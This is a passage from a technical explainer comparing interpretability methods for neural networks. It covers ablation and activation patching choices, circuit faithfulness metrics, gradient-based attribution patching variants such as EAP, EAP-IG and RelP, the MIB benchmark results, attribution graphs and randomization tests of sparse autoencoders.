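u(part i alone) − u(no parts).

LIME and SHAP combine the values of u(S) for many different sets S.

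Covert and colleagues wrote about input features, but their scheme extends to activations, because the layers after a given layer form a function whose inputs are that layer's activations. In the small network f = 1 − h, ablating the hidden neuron h is the same as occluding the only input of the function 1 − h.

| Method | Part removed | Replacement | Output watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
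| **Occlusion** | A patch of the image or another input feature | A fixed value, such as grey or zero | Class score | Fall when one part is missing |
| **LIME (images)** | Sets of image patches | A fixed value, such as grey | Class score | Slopes of a fitted linear model |
| **Kernel SHAP** | Sets of input features | Values from background data | Prediction | Shapley values |
| **Ablation** | The activation of a component | Zero, an average or a learned constant | Loss or logit difference | Change when one part, or everything outside a circuit, is missing |
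| **Activation patching** | The activation of a component | Its activation on another input | Usually the logit difference | Change when one part is replaced or restored |

The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to create more than 60 new methods. Ghorbani and Zou rank image filters by combining ablation with the Shapley summary. Zhang and colleagues classify both occlusion and path patching as direct perturbation.

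### What to put in place of the missing part

Zero is the simplest replacement, but its meaning depends on how the network encodes things, as Kindermans and colleagues showed with their shifted images. Similarly, inside a network, adding a constant to a component's activation and subtracting it in the next layer leaves the output unchanged but changes the effect of setting the activation to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

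An activation's average can still be a value it never takes. Suppose an activation a is −1 for half of all inputs and 1 for the other half, and the rest of the network computes |a|. The output is 1 whichever value a has. Zero ablation and mean ablation both set a to 0, which changes the output to 0 and makes the component look essential. Copying a from a different input gives −1 or 1 and leaves the output unchanged.

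Blurring an image region removes its fine detail but leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains. Covert and colleagues don't count this as full removal because the output can still depend on the blurred region. Li and Janson (2024) apply the same standard to activations in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, where they call an ablation total only if the replacement is independent of the current input. Causal tracing doesn't meet this standard because it only adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input words. It is also sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than the original experiments used.

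Resampling takes the replacement from real data. Kernel SHAP draws background values independently of the features that remain, which can produce impossible combinations. Covert and colleagues argue for drawing values that are plausible given the remaining features. They show that this is the only approach consistent with the standard rules of probability, but it is hard to compute.

Resampling an activation means replacing it with its value from a run on another input, which is a form of activation patching. The other input determines what gets removed. Heimersheim and Nanda take a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that represent the language. Zero ablation disrupts both at once. Resampling requires suitable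 pairs of prompts, which Li and Janson point out may be impossible to write for more general behaviours.

A replacement can also be learned. In optimal ablation, Li and Janson replace a component's activation A(x) with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x with A set to a), M(x))],

where M is the model, L measures how far the altered output is from the original one, and E is the average over inputs x. In the |a| example, a* can be 1 or −1, and the loss is 0. No total ablation can have a lower average loss. A random replacement drawn independently of the input only averages over the losses of various constants, and that average can't be lower than the loss of the best constant.

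### States that the network never meets

A fall in the output after removal can have two causes, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the network needed, and only this effect measures how much the removed part mattered. Spoofing happens when the replacement misleads the later layers, either by making the input look like a different one or by producing a combination that never arose in training. For example, a grey square over a husky's face hides the face, but it also gives the network a kind of picture it may never have seen.

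Optimal ablation gives an idea of how large the second effect can be. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. Since the learned constant contains no more information about the input than these replacements do, the difference must come from spoofing, which by this measure accounts for about two thirds of a typical mean-ablation effect.

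An ordinary deletion test for saliency maps removes the pixels that a map rates highest and checks how far the class score falls. But the network was not trained on images altered this way. For inputs, one way to address this is to retrain. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", also removes those pixels from the training images, then trains a new network and measures its accuracy.

But the new network may work differently from the original. Suppose a loan model relies on income and ignores tax paid, which contains almost the same information. An accurate explanation ranks income first. A model retrained without income can use tax instead and lose almost no accuracy, which makes the accurate explanation look wrong. Covert and colleagues raise the same issue about methods that train a separate model for each set of features, since the predictions no longer come from the original model. Another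 approach is to blank out random features while training a single network, so that it learns to treat blanks as missing values. This has to be done during training, so it can't help explain a model already in use.

Retraining is even less suitable for activations, because a network retrained without an attention head could build a different circuit for the same task. Researchers resample activations instead. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes the model too far from activations it could produce.

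A resampled activation is realistic by itself, but it may conflict with the model's other activations, as when one head receives information about the Louvre while the others still represent the Colosseum. Li and Janson found that resampling typically did more damage than mean ablation. A plausible reason is that an activation from another sentence pushes the model toward a specific wrong name, which an average doesn't do.

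### When either part is enough

Redundancy causes problems even when the replacement value is perfect. Suppose parts A and B both equal 1 in a clean run and 0 in a corrupted run, where the input has been altered to break the behaviour. If either part alone is enough, the output is min(1, A + B), as in the earlier examples. If both are needed, it is max(0, A + B − 1).

| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
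|---|---|---|
| **Clean run** | 1 | 1 |
| **Clean run with A removed** | 1 | 0 |
| **Corrupted run** | 0 | 0 |
| **Corrupted run with A restored** | 1 | 0 |

Removing A from the clean run doesn't reveal its role when B can do the job alone, and restoring A into the corrupted run doesn't reveal its role when B is also needed. Shapley values give each part 0.5 in both cases, so they show that A matters but not whether either part is enough or both are needed.

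Heimersheim and Nanda call the two experiments *noising* and *denoising*. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to find out which activations are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to find out which are enough to restore it. Occlusion is noising applied to inputs, so it gives both inputs of min(1, x1 + x2) a score of 0 at (1, 1), because the output stays at 1 when either input alone is set to 0. Starting from (0, 0) and restoring each input separately would give each a score of 1.

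In language models, backup heads like those that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small compensate when another head is removed, which makes noising less sensitive. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of another model in which such compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6, so the head would look less than a third as important as it is.

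Denoising a component also restores the results of earlier components that it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompt contains random words instead. Restoring the neuron's activation brings back "Prize", because that activation already reflects what the head did in the clean run. Restoring the head alone doesn't bring it back, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising finds both components. In contrast, restoring a pixel restores only that pixel, because the network doesn't compute one pixel from another.

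### Why the same circuit gets different scores

Circuit researchers usually reverse the deletion test: they ablate everything outside the circuit and check how much of the behaviour survives. Both tests have counterparts among the methods that Covert and colleagues describe. Some of these look for a small set of pixels whose removal destroys the prediction, and others for a small set that preserves it. The second kind of search can take the form

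maximise u(S) − λ|S|,

where |S| is the number of parts kept and λ is the price of each one. Li and Janson search for circuits in much the same way, by minimising the loss plus a penalty for size. The two fields even use the same shortcut. Instead of testing every subset, they give each part a dial between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept) and adjust the dials by gradient descent.

The score also depends on which output the researcher measures. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probabilities, because the same change in a logit can change a probability by very different amounts, depending on where it started. With two possible answers, adding 2 to the logit difference raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but one of 99% only to 99.9%. However, the logit difference can make damage to the model look like a partial repair. In a corrupted run the wrong answer has the higher logit, and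 a patch that merely breaks the model can lower it.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then rescored the GPT-2 name circuit in several ways. The original test, which replaced whole head activations with averages, had given a score of 87%. Ablating the connections between components instead gave much higher scores. Scores were generally lower when they used resampled activations rather than averages, and when they ablated at every word position rather than leaving the circuit intact at the positions where it is supposed to work.

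The version closest to the original hypothesis ablates connections and takes word positions into account. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning the isolated circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. A higher score therefore isn't necessarily a better match.

A circuit's score also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 500%, and averaging those gives 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score despite large errors in both directions, much as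 a surrogate model can fit well overall but badly near a particular input.

A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays gave a more extreme result. When every component of the model was replaced by its average, the model picked the right sport about a third of the time, as expected from guessing among three. When the activations were instead resampled from another prompt, accuracy was 0%, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, but this doesn't refute its discoverers' claim, because they were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not everything the model needs to do so.

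Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program to find out whether one method is correct. For each position in a text, the program outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection in this network carries only information about position, which is the same for every text of a given length. Resampling replaces that information with an identical copy, so the resulting circuit leaves the connection out, whereas zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection has to be included. Either circuit can be right, depending on whether keeping track of position is part of the task.

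When the researchers used the same type of ablation for the answer key and the search, all three search algorithms they tested recovered the correct circuit perfectly. The scores are unstable largely because they measure different things, like the scores of 0 and 0.5 at (1, 1). Miller and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state exactly which task they expect the circuit to perform.

Li and Janson argue for optimal ablation as a single standard. With 1,000 connections kept, their best circuit for the name task had 32% less loss under optimal ablation than under patching from matched prompts, 62% less than under mean ablation, and 88% less than under resampling. The ablation method also affects how the hand-built circuit compares with circuits found by search. Under the older methods, a search could find a circuit with fewer connections and about 85% less loss than the hand-built one,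 but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson conclude that the older scores had penalised the hand-built circuit for spoofing.

That conclusion assumes that the hand-built circuit is roughly right, which is what the score is supposed to test. The learned constants could also inflate a circuit's score. They can't indicate which name is correct in a given sentence, but they can steer the model towards names in general, and Li and Janson tune them together with the circuit. *MIB* also uses optimal ablation, but it fits each component's constant separately, before the search begins. This makes the constants less able to compensate for a poor circuit, though a constant fitted with every other component intact may work less well when hundreds are ablated.

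Controls can help whichever replacement value a researcher chooses. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copies attention-head activations from one prompt into another and credits the circuit with restoring the behaviour only if the effect is larger than in two controls. The first control takes activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different random tokens, which shows how much of the effect doesn't depend on the particular tokens. The second patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. These controls help avoid crediting a circuit with an effect that almost any patch would have produced, but they don't determine which kind of ablation is right.

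### Following a path and testing a role

Occluding a pixel affects everything computed from it, whereas path patching confines a change to a chosen route through the network. Path patching can therefore distinguish mechanisms that look identical when the whole activation changes. Suppose heads A and B both affect the output, and B reads from A. A might act only through B, or it might write to the output directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Removing A changes the output in both cases. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching only the direct path from A to the output, which changes the output only if A writes to it directly.

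A researcher can also test a claim about what a component represents. Causal scrubbing, a strict method for testing circuits, replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct. Miller and colleagues give the example of a component that supposedly detects whether a number is even. If the input is 4, the researcher can replace that component's activation with its activation on 10, and the output shouldn't change. If the output does change, the component passes on something besides evenness. The full method has to separate every path through the network, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it is often impractical for large models.

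Someone with access only to the input can change 4 to 10 and see whether the output stays the same, which tests whether the network as a whole treats the two numbers alike. The test can't show whether this component is responsible, because the change reaches every other component too.

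## Where does mechanistic work still rely on attribution methods?

Activation patching tests one component at a time, and each test takes another run of the model. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) estimates that testing k components on n prompts takes about n × k runs. That is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but the same model has 32,491 connections between components. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on a 1,024-token prompt, since the same neuron at another position counts as a separate component. That is too many to patch individually, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients, much as a saliency map does for pixels, and then patch only the components that look important.

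### Estimating a patch from a slope

Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the corrupted one. Let M(a) be the metric, such as the logit difference, when the component has activation a and the model computes everything after it as usual. Exact patching measures M(a′) − M(a). Close to a, the metric behaves almost like a straight line:

M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a.

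The estimated effect of the patch is therefore

(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a,

with the slope measured on the clean run. For a vector, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This is *attribution patching*, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described in 2022. Engineers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to delete.

One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the slopes. These three passes give an estimate for every component, however many there are.

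The formula also works for connections. A transformer component receives the sum of what earlier components have written, so corrupting only the connection from component u to component v changes v's input by z′ᵤ − zᵤ, the change in u's output. The estimate is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂M/∂(input of v).

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used attribution patching to find circuits, a method they called *edge attribution patching* (EAP). EAP scores every connection in the model and keeps the k connections with the largest absolute scores. For GPT-2 small, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, whereas patching each connection separately would take 32,491 runs.

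*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) calls the formula "essentially identical" to gradient times input measured against a reference input, which here is the corrupted prompt. People had applied this method to words and pixels since the 2010s, and it has the same known faults when applied to a model's internals.

### When the slope is flat

Suppose one component computes s = x1 + x2 and the later layers compute min(1, s). The clean input is (1, 1) and the corrupted input is (0, 0), so patching changes s from 2 to 0. The output really changes by

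min(1, 0) − min(1, 2) = −1.

But the slope at s = 2 is 0, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, even though the component determines the whole output. A second-order term wouldn't help, because the curvature there is also 0. Patching in the other direction overestimates the effect. The slope at s = 0 is 1, so the estimate for a move up to 2 is 2, but the output rises by only 1.

Integrated gradients solved this problem for inputs by averaging slopes along the path from the reference to the input, and the same method works here. At s = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the slopes are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, which gives the correct value, (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1.

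Hanna and colleagues applied this idea to connections and called the result EAP-IG. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts (the vectors that represent their tokens) in several proportions, run the model on each blend and average the slopes. They found five steps were enough in practice. In the example, their formula would place the five points at s = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so it would estimate −0.8. *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives the same flat-slope failure as the reason for using EAP-IG instead of plain EAP.

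With some metrics, the slope is zero for every component. One example is KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from those of the clean run. On the clean run itself, KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, so all its slopes are zero and attribution patching gives every component a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing other metrics. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because it takes slopes on blended inputs, where they aren't zero.

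Attention is another common source of flat slopes. The softmax function turns an attention head's scores into weights that add up to 1, and it flattens out when one position dominates. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first scores 8 higher than the second. The first position then gets 99.97% of the attention. If a patched query makes the two scores equal, that share falls to 50%, but the linear estimate is a fall of only 0.3 percentage points because the slope at the starting point is so small.

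Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among queries and keys in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. To fix this, they recompute the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and use the linear estimate only for the layers after it. In the example, this gives the correct fall of about 50 points, and only the effect of that fall on the output is estimated. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

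### Effects that cancel, and how to catch misses

A component can also get a score near zero because it has opposing effects on the output along two routes. Suppose it adds 1 directly and subtracts 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the linear estimate makes the indirect effect 10% too large, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the real value.

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, runs an extra backward pass for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that passes through that layer. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate for this component is 1. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of all the estimates, so the component no longer looks irrelevant. The benefit shrinks over many prompts, because two effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on the next.

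AtP* combines both fixes. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and counted how many runs each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that didn't use gradients, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP* did better still. They did not report how close the estimated effect sizes were to the true ones.

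Kramár and colleagues also recommend checking the estimates by actually patching the components, starting with the highest-ranked. This exposes components whose scores were too high, but it can miss those whose scores were too low, because the researcher stops before reaching them. To limit that risk, they patch random groups of the remaining components and compare the groups that include a given component with those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed. The bound assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up, which backup heads like those in GPT-2 small would violate.

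Attribution patching suits single neurons and attention heads better than whole layers. It relies on a linear approximation, and patching one neuron or head is a small change, which is closer to linear. Neurons and heads are also numerous, so the approximation saves more compute there. For whole layers, Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary patching, which is practical because there are few layers to test.

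### Better estimates and better circuits

Syed and colleagues tested whether EAP recovered circuits already worked out by hand for three tasks: the name task, completing the documentation of a Python function, and continuing "The war lasted from 1741 to 17" with a later year. They compared it with ACDC, the algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which removes connections one by one using real patching. EAP did better on two of the three tasks.

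Edge attribution patching (EAP) only roughly approximates the patching that Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) carries out. On the documentation task, EAP's estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as those effects on average. As one badly overestimated connection was moved gradually towards its corrupted value, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off. Running ACDC on the connections that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

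EAP could do well despite this because the test depended only on which connections ranked highest, and because hand-built circuits are an imperfect reference. Hanna and colleagues therefore corrupted every connection outside the circuit instead and measured how much of GPT-2 small's performance remained, on a scale from 0 (the corrupted model) to 1 (the full model). They tested circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks.

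When the task was matching a verb to its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are", EAP's circuits scored zero until they contained 1,000 connections. EAP had missed the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which the task requires, while EAP-IG gave it a high score. EAP-IG also scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP on completing a capital with its country, and about 0.1 higher on the year task. On the name task, circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG stayed at about 0.6 with the same metric.

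EAP-IG's estimates correlated better with the true effects (above 0.8 on every task) than EAP's did. They were also more accurate for the first 50 or so connections, which are the most important to get right when finding a circuit. However, its individual estimates weren't consistently closer to the true effects than EAP's.

The approximation sometimes outperformed exact patching. When the task was to name a category, as in "diamonds, and other gems", a version of EAP-IG found a circuit that fully restored performance, while neither circuit from exact patching did. Hanna and colleagues warn that the method may have done this by leaving out components that work against the right answer.

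Redundancy between components may be another reason. Suppose the output is min(1, A + B), with A and B both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Exact patching of A alone gives an effect of 0, because B is enough to keep the output at 1. EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted inputs, so A and B shrink together and each gets a score of −0.5. Like integrated gradients, it divides a joint effect between the components. If the blend changed only A, the estimate would be 0, matching exact patching. EAP-IG therefore does more than approximate single-component patching with less compute, and the difference can help it when components are redundant.

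Hanna and colleagues also show that overlap between circuits is a poor test of whether they function alike, because two circuits can share most of their components but differ in a connection the task depends on. The circuits for capitals and for categories shared 58% of the components found in either. The category circuit restored 61% of the performance on capitals, but the capital circuit restored only 20% of the performance on categories.

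### Relevance propagation inside a language model

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took a different method from the saliency literature. They kept the formula for attribution patching but replaced the slope with the coefficient that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns to the component:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ρ.

LRP's coefficient ρ differs from the slope mainly at the nonlinear steps. GPT-2's neurons compute x × Φ(x), where Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = −0.75 this function is near its minimum, so its slope is almost 0. LRP treats Φ(x) as a constant and uses its value there, 0.227, as the coefficient. If a patch moves x from −0.75 to 0, the neuron's output rises by 0.17. The slope gives an estimate of almost 0, while LRP's coefficient gives 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17. LRP's estimate is exact only because the patch ends at 0. For a patch to 2, the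 output rises by 2.12, but LRP's estimate is 0.62.

Normalisation is the other main difference. Transformers repeatedly divide their activations by a measure of their overall size. If an activation vector grows by 10%, the divisor does too and the result doesn't change, so the slope in that direction is 0. LRP holds the divisor constant. Kramár and colleagues mention that Nanda had recommended the same adjustment for attribution patching, so part of RelP's advantage may come from a change that doesn't require LRP.

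Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the name task. The figures are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Patched activation | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| GPT-2 small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| Gemma2-2B, residual stream | 0.391 | 0.769 |
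| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |

The improvement for MLPs in GPT-2 is large, and RelP still needs only three passes. Attention outputs often had little room for improvement. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model compared, RelP's correlations were between 0.55 and 0.62, so its near-perfect results on GPT-2 may not carry over to bigger models. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so it would not show whether every estimate was twice too large.

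RelP doesn't solve the flat-slope problem in every case. In ReLU networks, LRP's basic rule amounts to using the slope, so RelP would still give s a score of 0 at s = 2 in both small networks that compute min(1, s).

Gradient estimates matter even more when the components are latents of a sparse autoencoder, because there are so many of them. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues built *sparse feature circuits* by using integrated gradients to estimate how much each latent in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, contributes to behaviours such as making a verb agree with its subject. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the verb task with the same autoencoders. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and required a fraction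 of the computation.

The test excluded the first third of each circuit, because early components respond to particular words that may not recur in the test sentences. The circuits also include *error nodes*, which carry whatever the autoencoder's latents fail to reconstruct. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the error nodes for the residual stream, so the latents did not capture part of the computation.

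### Scores on a shared benchmark

Each of these methods did well in tests that its own developers had chosen. *MIB* compares methods on the same tasks, models and pairs of prompts, and keeps a private test set. Its basic measure for a circuit C in a model N is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. To avoid favoring one size of circuit, *MIB* measures f at sizes from 0.1% of the connections upwards and computes the area between f and 1. It calls this the *circuit-model distance*, and 0 is the best score. A second measure, the *circuit performance ratio*, is the area under f, and higher is better.

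*MIB* found that attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep were the best at finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report later results from a competition on the same benchmark. Some of the circuit-model distances were:

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, simple multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
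|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

All the gradient methods do far better than random. Averaging the slopes helps a lot for Qwen on the name task, but plain EAP did better on both of the Llama tasks shown here. Researchers have studied the name task most while developing these methods, so the harder tasks are probably a better guide to how the methods will do on something new.

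The methods rank differently by performance ratio. On the name task in GPT-2 small, EAP scored 1.20, EAP-IG with blended inputs 1.85, and exact patching of connections 2.30. In Qwen, EAP-IG scored 1.63 and exact patching 1.21. A ratio above 1 means that performance exceeds the full model's, so the distance is a better measure for understanding how the model works.

Both measures test a circuit by what it does. *MIB* also includes a model trained to implement a known circuit, so researchers can check the connections themselves. In that model, EAP scored a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it 73% of the time. The figure was 71% for EAP-IG on blended inputs and 81% for EAP-IG on blended activations, compared with about 50% for guessing.

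The entries in the competition mostly built on EAP and EAP-IG. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another dropped connections whose scores didn't have a stable sign across samples. Its distances were among the lowest on the name task, but on multiple choice with Llama its distance was 0.45, five times that of plain EAP. Only three teams entered, so the competition is weak evidence about which refinement is best.

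### How an attribution graph is built

Attribution patching ranks parts of the original model. An *attribution graph* aims to show how those parts pass information to one another on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Barez and colleagues treat circuit discovery with the replacement models that these graphs use as a separate branch.

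The researchers first train a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of latents, but it approximates the outputs of the model's MLPs instead of reconstructing an activation. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. The researchers then replace the MLPs with the transcoder to create the *replacement model*.

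Next, they adapt the replacement model to one prompt. They run the original model on it and record how much each head attends to each position, along with the divisors used in normalisation. The replacement model uses these values as constants. They also add an error node at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, though it may not compute that output in the same way.

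Between one latent and the next, everything is now linear. The total input to latent t, before its own nonlinearity, is a plain sum over the earlier nodes s:

input to t = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ + bₜ.

Here aₛ is the activation of node s, wₛₜ is the combined weight of all routes from s to t that don't pass through another latent, and bₜ is a constant. Each product aₛwₛₜ becomes an arrow in the graph. Suppose two latents contribute 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 1 × (−0.3) = −0.3, an error node contributes 0.4, and bₜ is 0. The total is 1.1, and over a third of it comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret.

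Each arrow is gradient times input, calculated in a model where the slopes are constant. The attributions into a latent are therefore complete by construction, without any averaging. LRP achieves something similar with the same devices, since its rules for transformers also treat attention weights and divisors as constants. (RelP holds the divisors constant but lets attention vary.)

The full graph is far too large to read, so the researchers prune it. They add up each node's influence over all its paths to the output, and drop nodes and arrows with little influence. They then group latents with similar meanings and test the resulting account in the original model by suppressing or strengthening a group and checking whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts.

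Freezing the attention patterns makes the attributions add up, but the graph then shows only what a head moved from one position to another, not why it attended there. For GPT-2's name circuit, a graph would show "Mary" passing through the name-mover heads to the output but leave out how the S-inhibition heads steered the name movers' attention to that name.

Inactive latents are also missing from the graph, because an activation of 0 contributes nothing to any sum. In the network 1 − ReLU(1 − s), for example, the hidden neuron is inactive at s = 2. If it were treated as a latent, the graph would omit it, although the whole rise in the output passes through it. This is another form of the flat-slope problem, since the gradient at s = 2 is also zero.

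The *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, shares some mathematics with attribution patching, since a Jacobian is a table of slopes, but it has a different purpose. Barez and colleagues group it with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which decode what an intermediate activation represents, rather than with methods for finding circuits.

### What an intervention can repair

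People often use saliency maps without testing them further. In mechanistic work, gradient scores can help researchers choose which components to test by experiment, which removes some of the weaknesses of gradient attribution. For example, patching an attention head can show that it has no effect even though noisy gradients gave it a high score, and can measure the size of an effect that the score got wrong. This improves on judging a heat map by eye, and it takes little compute once the list of candidates is short.

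Researchers who patch only the components with the highest attribution scores will miss any that were wrongly scored 0. For example, the slope of min(1, s) is 0 at s = 2, but patching s from 2 to 0 changes the output by −1. Averaged slopes, the softmax fix and random group tests make such misses less likely but don't rule them out. Redundant components are harder to find, because patching them one at a time can also show no effect.

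The user also still has to choose the reference. *MIB* points out that replacing a name in the prompt with a random one changes the task from producing the right name to preferring it over a random one. If the corrupted prompt removes the wrong information, a more accurate estimate is still an estimate of the wrong effect.

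## Do mechanistic methods pass randomization tests?

Researchers can test a mechanistic method as Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, by destroying what the network has learned, running the method again and comparing the results. If the method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they can randomize the network to see whether a result depends on anything the network learned, or randomize part of the SAE to see whether the result depends on the SAE's learned dictionary. Several popular measures of SAE quality do badly in both tests, although the latents themselves often differ in ways that those measures miss.

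### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model in which Gaussian noise replaces every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix
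- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings
- the model as it was at step 0, before any training
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector for each token it reads, so that the same word looks different every time

SAEs often have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to explain by hand, so researchers use a language model. Given the passages that activate a latent most, the model writes a short explanation. In a test called *fuzzing*, a language model then uses the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activate the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and a score of 1 means the model ranks every correct example above every incorrect one. Heap and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for both steps and scored 100 latents per autoencoder.

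In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The randomized versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control in how well the autoencoders reconstructed their activations. But the randomized versions scored relatively low in the smallest model, and the gap between trained and randomized versions narrowed in larger ones.

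Guided backpropagation failed because its map of an image hardly changed when the weights did, whereas here the latents can change completely while their average score stays the same. This result counts against using a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found learned computations, but it doesn't show that any particular latent is meaningless.

The average can hide cases like one latent from a fully randomized model, whose strongest activations were all on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its explanation described nouns for people or entities with authority over something, when "the token Stark" would have been enough.

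Heap and colleagues measured this kind of simplicity with the entropy of a latent's activation over tokens:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token t in its top examples. A latent that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which is what one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. Latents in the randomized models stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had latents that combined high entropy with a good explanation.

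Entropy can't replace the other scores, because the noise control also had high entropy even though its latents made no sense. Entropy can also be too low for a latent that depends on context. For example, a latent that responds to "bank" only in sentences about rivers has an entropy of 0.

### What random weights leave intact

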